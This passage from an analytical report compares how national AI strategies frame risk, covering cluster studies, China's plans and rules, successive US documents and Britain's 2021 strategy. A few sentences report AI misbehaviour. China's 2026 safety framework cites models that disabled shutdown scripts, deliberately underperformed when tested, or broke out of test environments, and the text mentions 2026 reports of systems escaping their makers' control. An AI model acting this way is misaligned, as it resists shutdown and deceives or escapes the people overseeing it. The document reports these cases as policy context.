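The most recent comparison is *How countries write their AI futures* by Antoine and Chalmers, published in the LSE Business Review in May 2026. They took the latest strategy from each of the 56 countries with a flagship strategy on x.Machina, an open-access map of AI policy they co-founded. They scored each document on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scores do not depend on keywords, so two governments can get similar scores even if they use different vocabulary.

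From the themes they built two scales. Governance orientation sets language about ethics and regulation against language about growth and innovation. Functional emphasis measures how much a government writes about what AI should deliver, including growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure. Growth and innovation count on both scales, so the two overlap. If a government added ten pages on innovation, its strategy would move toward the growth end of one scale and also rise on the other. This affects the map that Antoine and Chalmers drew more than their grouping of countries, for which they used all eight themes. They found four clusters:

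| Cluster | Some of the members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) | Canada, France, Germany, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | Australia, Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Colombia, Denmark, Ethiopia, Ireland, Italy, Moldova, Sweden, United States |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | Argentina, China, Estonia, Greece, India, Japan, Lithuania, Peru, Singapore |
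| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

Antoine and Chalmers sorted national AI strategies into four clusters, which do not match the familiar division of countries into followers of American innovation, European regulation or Chinese state direction. The United States is grouped with Bangladesh and Brazil, and China with India and Japan, neither of which is usually seen as following a Chinese model. EU members appear in all four clusters. Antoine and Chalmers also object that the three labels describe different things. The American label is about what AI should deliver, the European one is about how to govern it, and the Chinese one is about both.

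There is good evidence that the texts of the strategies don't fall into these blocs. Antoine and Chalmers also argue that the three-model account will mislead people who use it to anticipate regulation, and that reading the strategies is more reliable. The EU is a problem for this argument, because Germany and Italy are in different clusters but the same AI Act applies in both. A company that wanted to know its legal duties in Italy would learn more from Italy's EU membership than from its being in the same cluster as the United States.

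The cluster names describe groups and do not necessarily fit every member. For the United States, Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 action plan, in which the government asked for references to climate change to be removed from the AI Risk Management Framework, yet the plan is in a cluster whose name includes climate. Countries in different clusters can also be similar in some respects. Scotland, whose strategy is also in the x.Machina data, is in a different cluster from China but has almost the same functional emphasis.

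Governance orientation doesn't measure how worried or optimistic a government is about AI. None of the eight themes is risk, and neither end of the scale corresponds to worry or optimism. A government may write about ethics because it fears that AI will harm people, or because it hopes that trust will speed up adoption. Similarly, a government that wants fewer rules still has to write about regulation. Statements that AI reduces a risk are probably counted under several themes, with medical diagnosis under public services and flood warnings under climate. Warnings about falling behind foreign competitors most likely raise the scores for growth and innovation, so a strategy full of them could look like one of the most optimistic.

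### Where the studies disagree

The table sets the two closest state types from Djeffal and colleagues beside the clusters from Antoine and Chalmers:

| Country | Closest state types, strategies to 2020 | Cluster, latest strategies |
|---|---|---|
| China | Regulatory 0.75, entrepreneurial 0.71 | Balanced (Economic + Public) |
| France | Self-regulation 0.65, market-oriented 0.55 | Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) |
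| Germany | Entrepreneurial 0.75, regulatory 0.63 | Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) |
| Japan | Entrepreneurial 0.79, self-regulation 0.62 | Balanced (Economic + Public) |
| South Korea | Entrepreneurial 0.73, regulatory 0.54 | Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) |
| Sweden | Self-regulation 0.72, market-oriented 0.53 | Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) |
| United States | Market-oriented 0.58, self-regulation 0.57 | Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) |

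The United States and Sweden look alike in both columns. But France and Germany share a cluster and are near opposites by state type, while China and Germany are close by state type and belong to different clusters. Some of this mismatch must arise because Djeffal and colleagues counted planned measures, while Antoine and Chalmers scored themes in the text. A government can write many pages about ethics and plan only one related measure.

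France is the most puzzling case. Bareis and Katzenbach called the French vision statist, and the French report describes the state as a key driver of change, yet Djeffal and colleagues gave France 0.04 as an entrepreneurial state, almost the lowest score in their sample. The strategy's length probably explains the low score. Djeffal and colleagues expected an entrepreneurial state to have an above-average number of certain kinds of instruments, and they found only 21 instruments of any kind in the French strategy, compared with 219 in China's. Sweden also had 21 and Austria had 10. France, Sweden and Austria all came out closest to the self-regulation-promoting type, perhaps mainly because their governments had written down few plans. Some of the difference between active and passive states may therefore reflect how long their documents are.

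Djeffal and colleagues found significant correlations between state type and the number of measures about responsibility. Nearly all of these correlations disappeared when they used the share of such measures in each strategy instead.

How a country's approach to AI is classified also depends on which document researchers use and when it was written. Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* described Western countries, led by the United States, as largely focused on the dangers of AI, and China as almost exclusively focused on research and development. Antoine and Chalmers used a plan from the second Trump administration and put the United States in a growth-oriented cluster. They add that a shorter set of legislative recommendations from March 2026 would have placed the country elsewhere on their map.

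A change of government does not explain the disagreement about China. Djeffal and colleagues scored China 0.75 as a regulatory state and the United States 0.38, using strategies from 2020 or earlier. China's strategy was so long that it could contain a lot of research policy and still include more regulation than most others. Its emphasis on regulation therefore looks greater when measured by total amount than by share of the text, so the contrast Brookings draws is too simple at best.

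The samples also leave out different countries. Djeffal and colleagues chose countries from the EU, the OECD and the G20, which excluded most poorer countries, and Ulnicane's documents came only from the EU and the United States. Antoine and Chalmers included Ethiopia, Malawi and Bangladesh, but their 56 countries are well short of the 95 that have a strategy. Faveri and Bhasin compared 74 strategies, mainly by subject.

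### AI as cause and AI as remedy

None of the categories described so far cleanly separates AI as the cause of a danger from AI as the remedy for one. Djeffal and colleagues came closest when they looked at responsibility, which 400 of their 1,829 measures referred to. They labeled 12.7 percent of all measures "safeguarding," meaning that the measures protected people's rights and interests while others used AI, and 7.1 percent "proactiveness," meaning that the measures used AI itself to achieve a social or ethical goal. Proactive measures included a Chinese plan for early warnings about energy use and pollution and a South Korean plan to improve construction safety.

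If safeguarding stands for "AI creates a risk" and proactiveness for "AI reduces a risk", the balance score is

(12.7 − 7.1) / (12.7 + 7.1) = +0.28

On this rough measure, governments planned more protection against AI than protection using AI. The two were almost equal in China, Luxembourg and Malta, so those countries would score close to zero.

The +0.28 figure is an approximation. Some safeguarding measures concern legal certainty in data markets, which has as much to do with adoption as with harm. Some proactive measures aim to improve quality of life and do not address any danger. Long strategies also weigh more in the total, and China, Japan and South Korea together supplied about a quarter of all the instruments. The largest distortion probably comes from counting measures instead of statements. If a minister promises that AI will diagnose cancer earlier and the only measure that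 follows is a research grant, a coder may record a public investment with no reference to responsibility. The promise would count as an "AI reduces a risk" statement but would not appear in these figures. The balance in the wording of the strategies is therefore likely to be lower than +0.28, and it could be negative.

The figure is also old, because Djeffal and colleagues stopped collecting strategies two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and three years before the Bletchley summit. Zhumadilov's frame scores for 86 countries cover far more governments, but the results are too preliminary to use for choosing between the rival classifications.

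## China: a growth plan followed by early binding rules

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its first national AI strategy, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, in July 2017. Commentators usually treat the plan as a blueprint for growth, and Antoine and Chalmers put China in a cluster where economic and public-service themes lead. The plan also included a timetable for AI laws, and China had three sets of binding AI rules before the EU's AI Act came into force.

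### The 2017 plan under the four codes

DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017) is a full English translation of the State Council's plan by four specialists. The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when China was to be the world's main center of AI innovation. Most passages about growth mention no danger, so they fit none of the four codes. The exceptions concern foreign competition and fit the "falling behind" code.

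| Code | Dangers in the plan | Remedies in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI reduces a risk | Crime, terrorism, unrest, natural disasters, epidemics, unsafe food, pollution | Monitoring and early-warning systems that use AI |
| AI creates a risk | Job losses, privacy violations, ethical problems, AI that is hard to control | Retraining, laws, ethics codes, safety assessments |
| Falling behind | Weaker chips, algorithms and basic research than in developed countries | Research funding, recruitment of foreign scientists |
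| To adoption | Unsettled law, lack of public support | Early laws on driverless cars and service robots, publicity |

Claims that AI reduces risk are most common in the passages on social governance and public security. The State Council wanted AI to warn of earthquakes and floods. It also wanted video analysis and biometric identification for criminal investigations and counterterrorism. It wrote that AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability.

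The State Council presented unrest as the danger and AI as the protection, so a coder should give this sentence the same code as flood warnings. A citizen whose mood the authorities are tracking might well see AI as the danger, though, and a high count for "AI reduces a risk" would not show that some of the protection is surveillance. Recording separately whom the AI is supposed to protect, and from what, would help.

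The State Council also acknowledged early in the plan that AI could cause harm, including "transformation of employment structures" and "violations of personal privacy". It treated employment as the first priority and social ethics as a longer-term one. It planned to retrain workers in simple, repetitive jobs. It also planned algorithm tests, accountability rules, and emergency procedures to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable".

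The State Council listed "robot alienation" among the problems that countries should study together, but the phrase is hard to classify. The Chinese word for alienation, *yihua*, can mean that a thing becomes foreign or hostile to the people who made it, so the phrase may be an early reference to loss of control. It may also refer to how robots affect human relationships.

Most of the plan's statements about adoption are in its passages on law. The State Council wanted safety laws for driverless cars and service robots soon, "to lay a legal foundation for the rapid application of new technology". Like the European Commission three years later, it expected regulation to speed up the use of AI. It planned rules in some areas by 2020, a first system of AI laws by 2025 and a fuller one by 2030.

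### Limits on the state, and other omissions

The State Council planned for police, courts and the armed forces to use AI but set no limits on that use. The plan contains no conditions for facial recognition, no way for a defendant to challenge an AI analysis of evidence, and no independent body to supervise the police. The State Council did promise tougher penalties for data abuse and privacy violations, but in a passage about self-discipline in the AI industry.

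This counts as an omission because the State Council knew that AI threatened privacy, and the plan covered public security. China's Personal Information Protection Law applies to state bodies, but it dates from 2021 and lets them process data without telling people if doing so would interfere with official duties.

The plan also does not mention autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. The State Council wanted AI to support military command and defense equipment, and governments had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014. The plan does not mention algorithmic discrimination either, a subject Chinese regulators took up five years later.

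### Binding rules from 2022

The 2017 plan suggested that China would regulate AI, probably starting with driverless cars and robots. It also put the science ministry in charge of carrying out the plan. But the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, took the lead on regulation and began with what people see online.

| Subject | In force | Main duties of providers |
|---|---|---|
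| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register algorithms that can influence public opinion; let users turn off personalized recommendations; avoid unfair price differences between customers; protect the pay and rest of delivery workers |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Label content that could mislead the public; verify users' identities; tell users to get consent before altering someone's face or voice |
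| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Use lawful training data; keep output in line with "core socialist values"; pass a security assessment if the service can influence public opinion |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add visible labels for users and hidden ones in the file's metadata |

The generative AI rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so a laboratory can train a very capable system without falling under them.

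In 2026 the regulators finalized rules on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the government still encourages such services in principle. According to a University of Cologne blog, providers must alert users after two hours of continuous use and may not make it hard to leave a conversation. They need a security assessment at launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes stricter enforcement this year, driven by the labeling duties and new rules for particular sectors.

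### Voluntary frameworks and a safety network

China discusses the dangers of more advanced AI mainly in non-binding documents. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to build agreement among governments, companies and researchers on how to prevent AI risks. A year later it published version 2.0, which has five levels of risk from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

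TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) is much more specific about loss of control than the 2017 plan. The committee cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads. Yet promoting innovation is still the "first priority". The committee also lists foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk, which counts as a statement about falling behind under the four codes.

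The framework may matter more than its voluntary status suggests. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers thought version 2.0 could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark when supervising AI products.

China does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. Its self-described counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which AI Safety in China describes as a coalition of universities, research institutes, AI companies and think tanks. Its members announced it at the Paris summit in February 2025. It was still active in July 2026, when it organized a closed meeting in Shanghai on AI and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue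 on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but it is a weak substitute for a public body that tests models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names eight Chinese ministries, agencies and military bodies with a stake in the matter and concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

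### AI Plus and the plan for 2026 to 2030

In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. Much of its wording reappears in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets China's priorities for 2026 to 2030. The plan is not a national AI strategy, because it covers the whole economy, but it carries more authority than most such strategies.

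*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in *AI Safety in China* by the Beijing organization Concordia AI, examines all 30 mentions of AI in China's plan. The government promises to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments, and to manage risk throughout an AI system's life with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only specific dangers in the plan are those to jobs, which come up repeatedly, and "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". The government also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development" but names no danger specific to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks).

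Much of this dates from 2017, when the State Council listed employment and privacy among the risks and called for early warning of security problems caused by AI. The newer plan adds deepfakes and much more detail about procedures. Its tone is also calmer. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls it "remarkably subdued", although AI has a larger place in this plan than in the previous one.

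According to a report covered in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), China once focused solely on developing generative AI and now emphasizes regulation too. That is hard to reconcile with the binding rules on generative AI that China issued in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. In March 2026, however, Concordia AI saw no sign that a general AI law was imminent and expected legislators to keep adding AI clauses to existing laws.

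### Did risk framing hold the West back?

A Lowy Institute article argues that these differences in framing affect how fast countries adopt AI. In the West, it says, governments present AI as a threat, which gives them a "negative mandate" to restrict it. Authority is then split among regulators with different priorities, and hospitals and schools wait for guidance that is late or contradictory. In China, by the article's account, the government presents AI as part of a national mission, which justifies central coordination and gives institutions a clear signal to go ahead. Its main examples are the White House's AI Bill of Rights and the EU's AI Act for the West, and the 2017 plan for China.

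The timing of China's rules counts against the simple version of the argument that a mission frame leads to deployment without constraint. China's rules on recommendation algorithms came into force seven months before the White House published its AI Bill of Rights, which was never binding. China's rules on generative AI preceded the EU's duties for general-purpose models by two years.

The article also compares different kinds of documents, and an industrial plan will nearly always sound more ambitious than a statement of rights or a law. A reader who compared China's generative AI rules with the American action plan of 2025 could conclude that China is the more cautious country. The article quotes the 2017 plan on national power and rejuvenation but does not mention its paragraphs on jobs, privacy and control.

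The argument is stronger when it rests on the clarity of rules rather than their absence. A company that knows which algorithm to register and which assessment to pass may launch a product sooner than one facing no specific law and four cautious regulators. The article's evidence fits this version better. In conversations with 25 Australian, Chinese and American professionals, some described staff using AI informally because nobody had told them what was allowed. But 25 conversations cannot show that framing caused the confusion. According to the article, China's mission language legitimized an existing capacity for central control. That capacity alone could explain the clearer signals.

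Defenders of the Lowy argument could reply that China's rules mainly protect the government's control of information, rather than address risk from AI. They would have a good case. The duty to register or undergo an assessment often depends on whether a service can influence public opinion. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares government rules and company policies, and finds that Chinese regulators make companies guard against "subverting state power" and "undermining national unity", requirements it calls censorship. Even China's first national standards on AI security focused on current harms rather than emerging dangers from frontier AI, according to AI Safety in China.

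Still, political control cannot explain the protections for delivery workers, the ban on unfair pricing or the reminders to people who spend hours with a chatbot. The reply also does little to rebut the Lowy argument, which is about adoption, because a company that has to delay a chatbot over what it might say about the Communist Party faces a constraint on deployment, whatever the reason.

The reply is more convincing as a warning against treating China's early rules as evidence of concern about advanced AI. That concern has grown, and in September 2026 AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. None of the five sets of binding rules is mainly about either danger. But the rules have given regulators experience assessing AI services before release, and those assessments could be extended to dangerous capabilities if the government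 required it.

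## United States: framing that changes with each administration

Because China and the United States have very different political systems, comparing them makes it hard to isolate the effects of framing. Comparing successive US administrations largely avoids this problem. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, and President Joe Biden signed a very different one in October 2023. Trump's second administration then published an action plan in July 2025 and recommendations to Congress in March 2026.

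The four documents differ in kind. An executive order instructs federal agencies, while the 2026 document is a request for Congress to pass laws. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out that this goes beyond the high-level strategy of earlier White House documents. The 2026 document may leave out some subjects because they do not need a new law. The differences between the documents are also one reason why Antoine and Chalmers found that the country's place on their map depends on which document they use.

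### Four documents under the four codes

| Code | February 2019 | October 2023 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI creates a risk | Loss of privacy and civil liberties, only implied | Fraud, discrimination, disinformation, job losses, weapons, evasion of human control | Weapons, cyberattacks, deepfakes, job losses | Self-harm and sexual exploitation of minors, scams, higher electricity bills |
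| AI reduces a risk | Almost nothing | Weak points in government software | Cyberattacks, disease | Nothing |
| Falling behind | Rivals acquiring American technology | Loss of leadership, mentioned briefly | Losing a race for dominance, a power grid that lags China's | State laws that hurt competitiveness |
| To adoption | Barriers to use, public distrust | Distrust, mentioned briefly | Red tape, distrust, slow organizations | State laws that burden AI use |

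(The last row includes rules that slow the development of AI as well as its use, because the American documents rarely separate the two.)

The White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) does not contain the word "risk". Trump described the United States as the world leader in AI and mainly wanted to keep it there. He told agencies to "reduce barriers to the use of AI technologies" and gave the budget office 180 days to write guidance for regulators. He also ordered a plan, which officials could classify, to protect the American advantage from foreign competitors.

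One principle in the 2019 order is hard to code. Trump wanted the government to build public trust and protect civil liberties and privacy "in order to fully realize the potential of AI technologies". If AI violated someone's privacy, that person would suffer the loss, which supports the code "AI creates a risk". But Trump never described how AI might violate privacy, and the stated purpose is wider use, so the code "to adoption" fits better. He could have been more specific, since the Obama administration had already advised regulators in 2016 to consider both the risks that AI might reduce and those it might increase.

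The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also known as Executive Order 14110, opens with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The same paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security. Biden signed the order eleven months after ChatGPT's release, so the change in framing since 2019 is probably due partly to the technology and only partly to the change of president.

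The most technical passages in Biden's order concern "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: such a model might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third example, published just before the Bletchley summit, clearly describes loss of control.

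Companies that developed such models had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, an existing law on supplies for national defense. This was light but binding regulation, since companies had to inform the government but did not need its permission to release a model.

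In the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three of Trump's advisers wrote that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance" and that the opportunity was "ours to seize, or to lose". They used the word "dangerous" once, to describe the Biden administration's actions on AI. They addressed risks from AI itself in the last of their three general principles, after workers' interests and freedom from ideological bias.

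The meaning of "bias" also changed between the two administrations, which a count of the word would not show. Biden was worried about AI that treats people unfairly when they apply for a job, a home or medical care. Trump's advisers were worried about politically slanted answers from AI and wanted the government to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias".

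The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the word "risk" only once, in a request for laws to protect minors from sexual exploitation and self-harm. When discussing frontier models, it refers instead to "national security considerations" and "potential concerns". The administration was much blunter about state laws, writing that Congress should replace them with one "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "fifty discordant ones" because a patchwork of rules would make the country less competitive.

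### National security risks stayed in the 2025 plan

Near its end, the 2025 plan says that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near ...", although its introduction gives little sign of this concern. It lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, which is close to Biden's list. It calls for federal experts to evaluate frontier models for these risks together with the developers.

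The government gave a partly new reason for the tests. It argued that because American companies lead in AI, the risks in their models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". Testing an American model therefore also shows what a rival may soon be able to do, which fits the idea of a race.

On biology, the government expected new cures but warned that AI could help people make harmful pathogens. It wanted every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. Although it attacked red tape elsewhere in the plan, the government wanted to enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

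The plan also includes a research program on interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its output), control, and robustness (resistance to attackers' attempts to make a model misbehave). The Institute for Law & AI judged each proposed interpretability step useful for the security of frontier AI. It added that the expertise to guard against weapons risks should be a bipartisan priority.

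Most of the dangers that the US strategy still names after the change of administration involve a foreign state, a terrorist or a criminal. It no longer mentions most of the harms that companies and public agencies might do to ordinary people. Deepfakes and job losses are partial exceptions. The government worries about fake evidence in court. It promises in the introduction that AI will complement people's work, "not replacing it", but later offers retraining to workers whom AI has displaced.

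### What each document dropped

| Change | Subjects that dropped out | Later practice |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | Lower barriers for companies that use AI | New reporting duties for developers |
| 2023 to 2025 | Discrimination, disinformation, market power, surveillance of workers, evasion of human control | End of the reporting duties, but also a consumer-protection probe in 2026 |
| 2025 to 2026 | Biosecurity, interpretability, tests for weapons risks | Work on tests continued, mostly out of public view |

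The second row is the clearest case of an omission that accompanied a change in practice, but the practice changed first. Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025, six months before the plan appeared. The reporting duties ended with the order because they depended on it. Three days later he signed another order that made it policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Both the new policy and the omissions followed from the election, so the omissions did not cause the change.

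Discrimination meets every condition for an omission from the 2025 plan. The government knew about the risk from Biden's order, and the risk fell within the plan's scope. Trump's advisers even wanted to cut references to diversity from the AI Risk Management Framework. Evasion of human control is a less clear case. The plan funds research on AI control systems, so the subject is present, but the government presented this research mainly as a way to use AI more fully in defense and did not mention deception by AI systems.

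The omissions in the March 2026 document are even weaker evidence, because the 2025 plan still covered biosecurity and interpretability, and the 2026 document was a list of requests to Congress. But Congress could have given frontier model testing secure funding and a legal basis, and the administration did not explicitly ask for either. It asked only that security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models.

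Three months later, Trump returned to frontier models in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Its policy statement is mostly about cyber defense and protecting American technology from theft. But the order also lets developers give the government exclusive access to a new model for up to thirty days before a wider release. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

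Biden and Trump both singled out the most capable models for special attention. Biden required developers to report models trained with more than a published amount of computing power. Trump used a capability test to identify the models and let developers decide whether to give access to them. A capability test is arguably the better way to find dangerous models, since training compute is only a rough sign of what a model can do, but outsiders cannot check Trump's test because it is classified.

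### One institute, three names

Biden's order had told NIST, the federal standards institute, to write guidelines for testing AI, and the government set up the AI Safety Institute there in November 2023. In June 2025, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the AI Safety Institute's first change of name, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

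The center's mandate changed less than Lutnick's remark suggests. It was still to reach voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its new tasks were to look for backdoors in foreign AI systems, track international competition in AI, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

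Carvao (2025) argued that the institute's new name marked a shift away from reducing long-term risk and toward speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The mandate supports MacKenzie on the testing of dangerous capabilities, but Carvao is right that the institute's wider purpose has changed, because it now lobbies against foreign regulation, whereas before it only studied risk.

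The work on chemistry has outlasted its original framing. In February 2025, before the renaming, the institute announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports the first result, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67 percent of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use.

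Scale published these results when the center had stopped publishing its own. Members of Congress began asking in August why the center no longer released its reports on AI systems, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The center's director had lost the job in April within days of being hired. The next director resigned in July, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has since run the center as acting director.

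The center took its second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order of September 2026 required federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump said the term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", whereas Biden's phrase had been "promise and peril".

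Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

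The center and its testing work survived, but it now has less independence and publishes less. The 2025 plan gave little reason to expect this. It assigned the center a key role in many tasks and called for recruiting leading AI researchers. The center's weakness has more to do with its legal position. No law established it, so the Commerce Department can rename or redirect it with a press statement. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a Republican bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding. A law would make the center harder to abolish but would not by itself stop political pressure on its findings.

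### State laws and existing federal powers

In the 2025 plan, the government said it should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Trump went further that December with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In it, he accused Biden of an "attempt to paralyze this industry". He told federal agencies to review state AI laws, challenge some of them in court and attach conditions to certain federal funds. He exempted state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI.

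A president cannot cancel state laws by order. That usually takes preemption, in which a federal law overrides state law, and Congress had already resisted it. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A later attempt to put preemption into the annual defense bill failed after broad bipartisan opposition, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The administration therefore asked Congress again in its March 2026 recommendations, with a longer list of exceptions. Under the proposal, states could keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, but they could not regulate AI development or punish developers for what other people do with their models.

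States have continued to pass AI laws. New York's governor signed a law on frontier models eight days after Trump's order. California's law on such models, which makes developers publish their safety test results, took effect in January 2026, and in September the state's governor signed two bills on independent audits of AI systems. Colorado, however, moved in the direction Trump wanted. In May it replaced its law on high-risk AI with a narrower duty to tell people when AI helps make decisions in areas such as jobs and housing. But business groups had opposed the original law for other reasons, so it is hard to know how much the federal pressure mattered.

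The federal government has also used existing powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring export licenses for certain frontier models from the AI company Anthropic. Export controls fit the 2025 plan's concern with keeping American technology from adversaries, although the plan proposed controls on chips and the machines that make them, not on models.

The probe by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, fits the plan much less well. The plan called for a review of the FTC's earlier investigations so that they would not "unduly burden AI innovation". But in October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives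 and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

Events probably explain this better than framing does. In September, after alarming reports of AI systems that escaped their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to ABC News. The administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply, but it has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. Someone who had read only the 2025 plan could have predicted the campaign against state laws and the continued interest in weapons risks, but probably not the FTC's investigation of the leading AI companies over safety a year later.

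## United Kingdom and Canada: safety institutes without a general AI law

The United Kingdom and Canada each have a public institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and neither has a general AI law. Their first national AI strategies were less alike. In its 2021 strategy, the British government warned about AI systems that might act against human interests. Canada's 2017 strategy was a plan to fund research and mentioned no dangers from AI.

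### The British warning of 2021

Near the end of its 2021 strategy, the UK government wrote that it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the "unforeseeable changes" such a system would bring. A non-aligned system is one whose goals differ from what people want. The passage belongs under "AI creates a risk", and the danger it describes comes from the system itself. A few lines later, the government distinguished "bad actors using AI" from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". The 2025 American plan dealt mainly with bad actors.

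This was unusual for a document published 14 months before ChatGPT. Neither China's 2017 plan nor Trump's 2019 order had clearly described loss of control. The British strategy acknowledged that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept" but said concern about it was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". It also said that the government's first focus was on existing systems, and that AI could change society long before any system "wakes up".

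The warning is a very small part of a strategy more than 60 pages long, and the ministers' foreword is about becoming an "AI superpower". *Innovation and opportunity* (Kazim, Almeida and colleagues, 2021) treats the strategy primarily as a "signalling" document. On that reading, the government may have used the sentence about AGI to show researchers and other governments that Britain took the subject seriously, without committing to much.

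The government did attach some actions to the warning. It planned to set up teams within six months to monitor developments in AI safety. The Office for AI, the unit in charge of the strategy, was to coordinate work on long-term risks and check how much technical expertise the government had. Officials were also to work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers on catastrophic risks. In the strategy's summary, the aim of this last task is to learn how the public sector can "safely advance AI" as well as mitigate catastrophic risks, while the detailed list includes only the aim to "anticipate and prevent" them. Someone coding the summary alone would get a slightly more optimistic picture.

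None of these actions put a duty on companies. In the same chapter, the government defended its 2018 policy of leaving AI to existing regulators in areas such as medicine, finance and data protection. It argued that most harms from AI are extensions of older problems and that the details depend on how people use a system. It also argued that sector regulators can act faster than Parliament can agree on a general regime, and that the effects of AI are hard to separate from those of other technologies.

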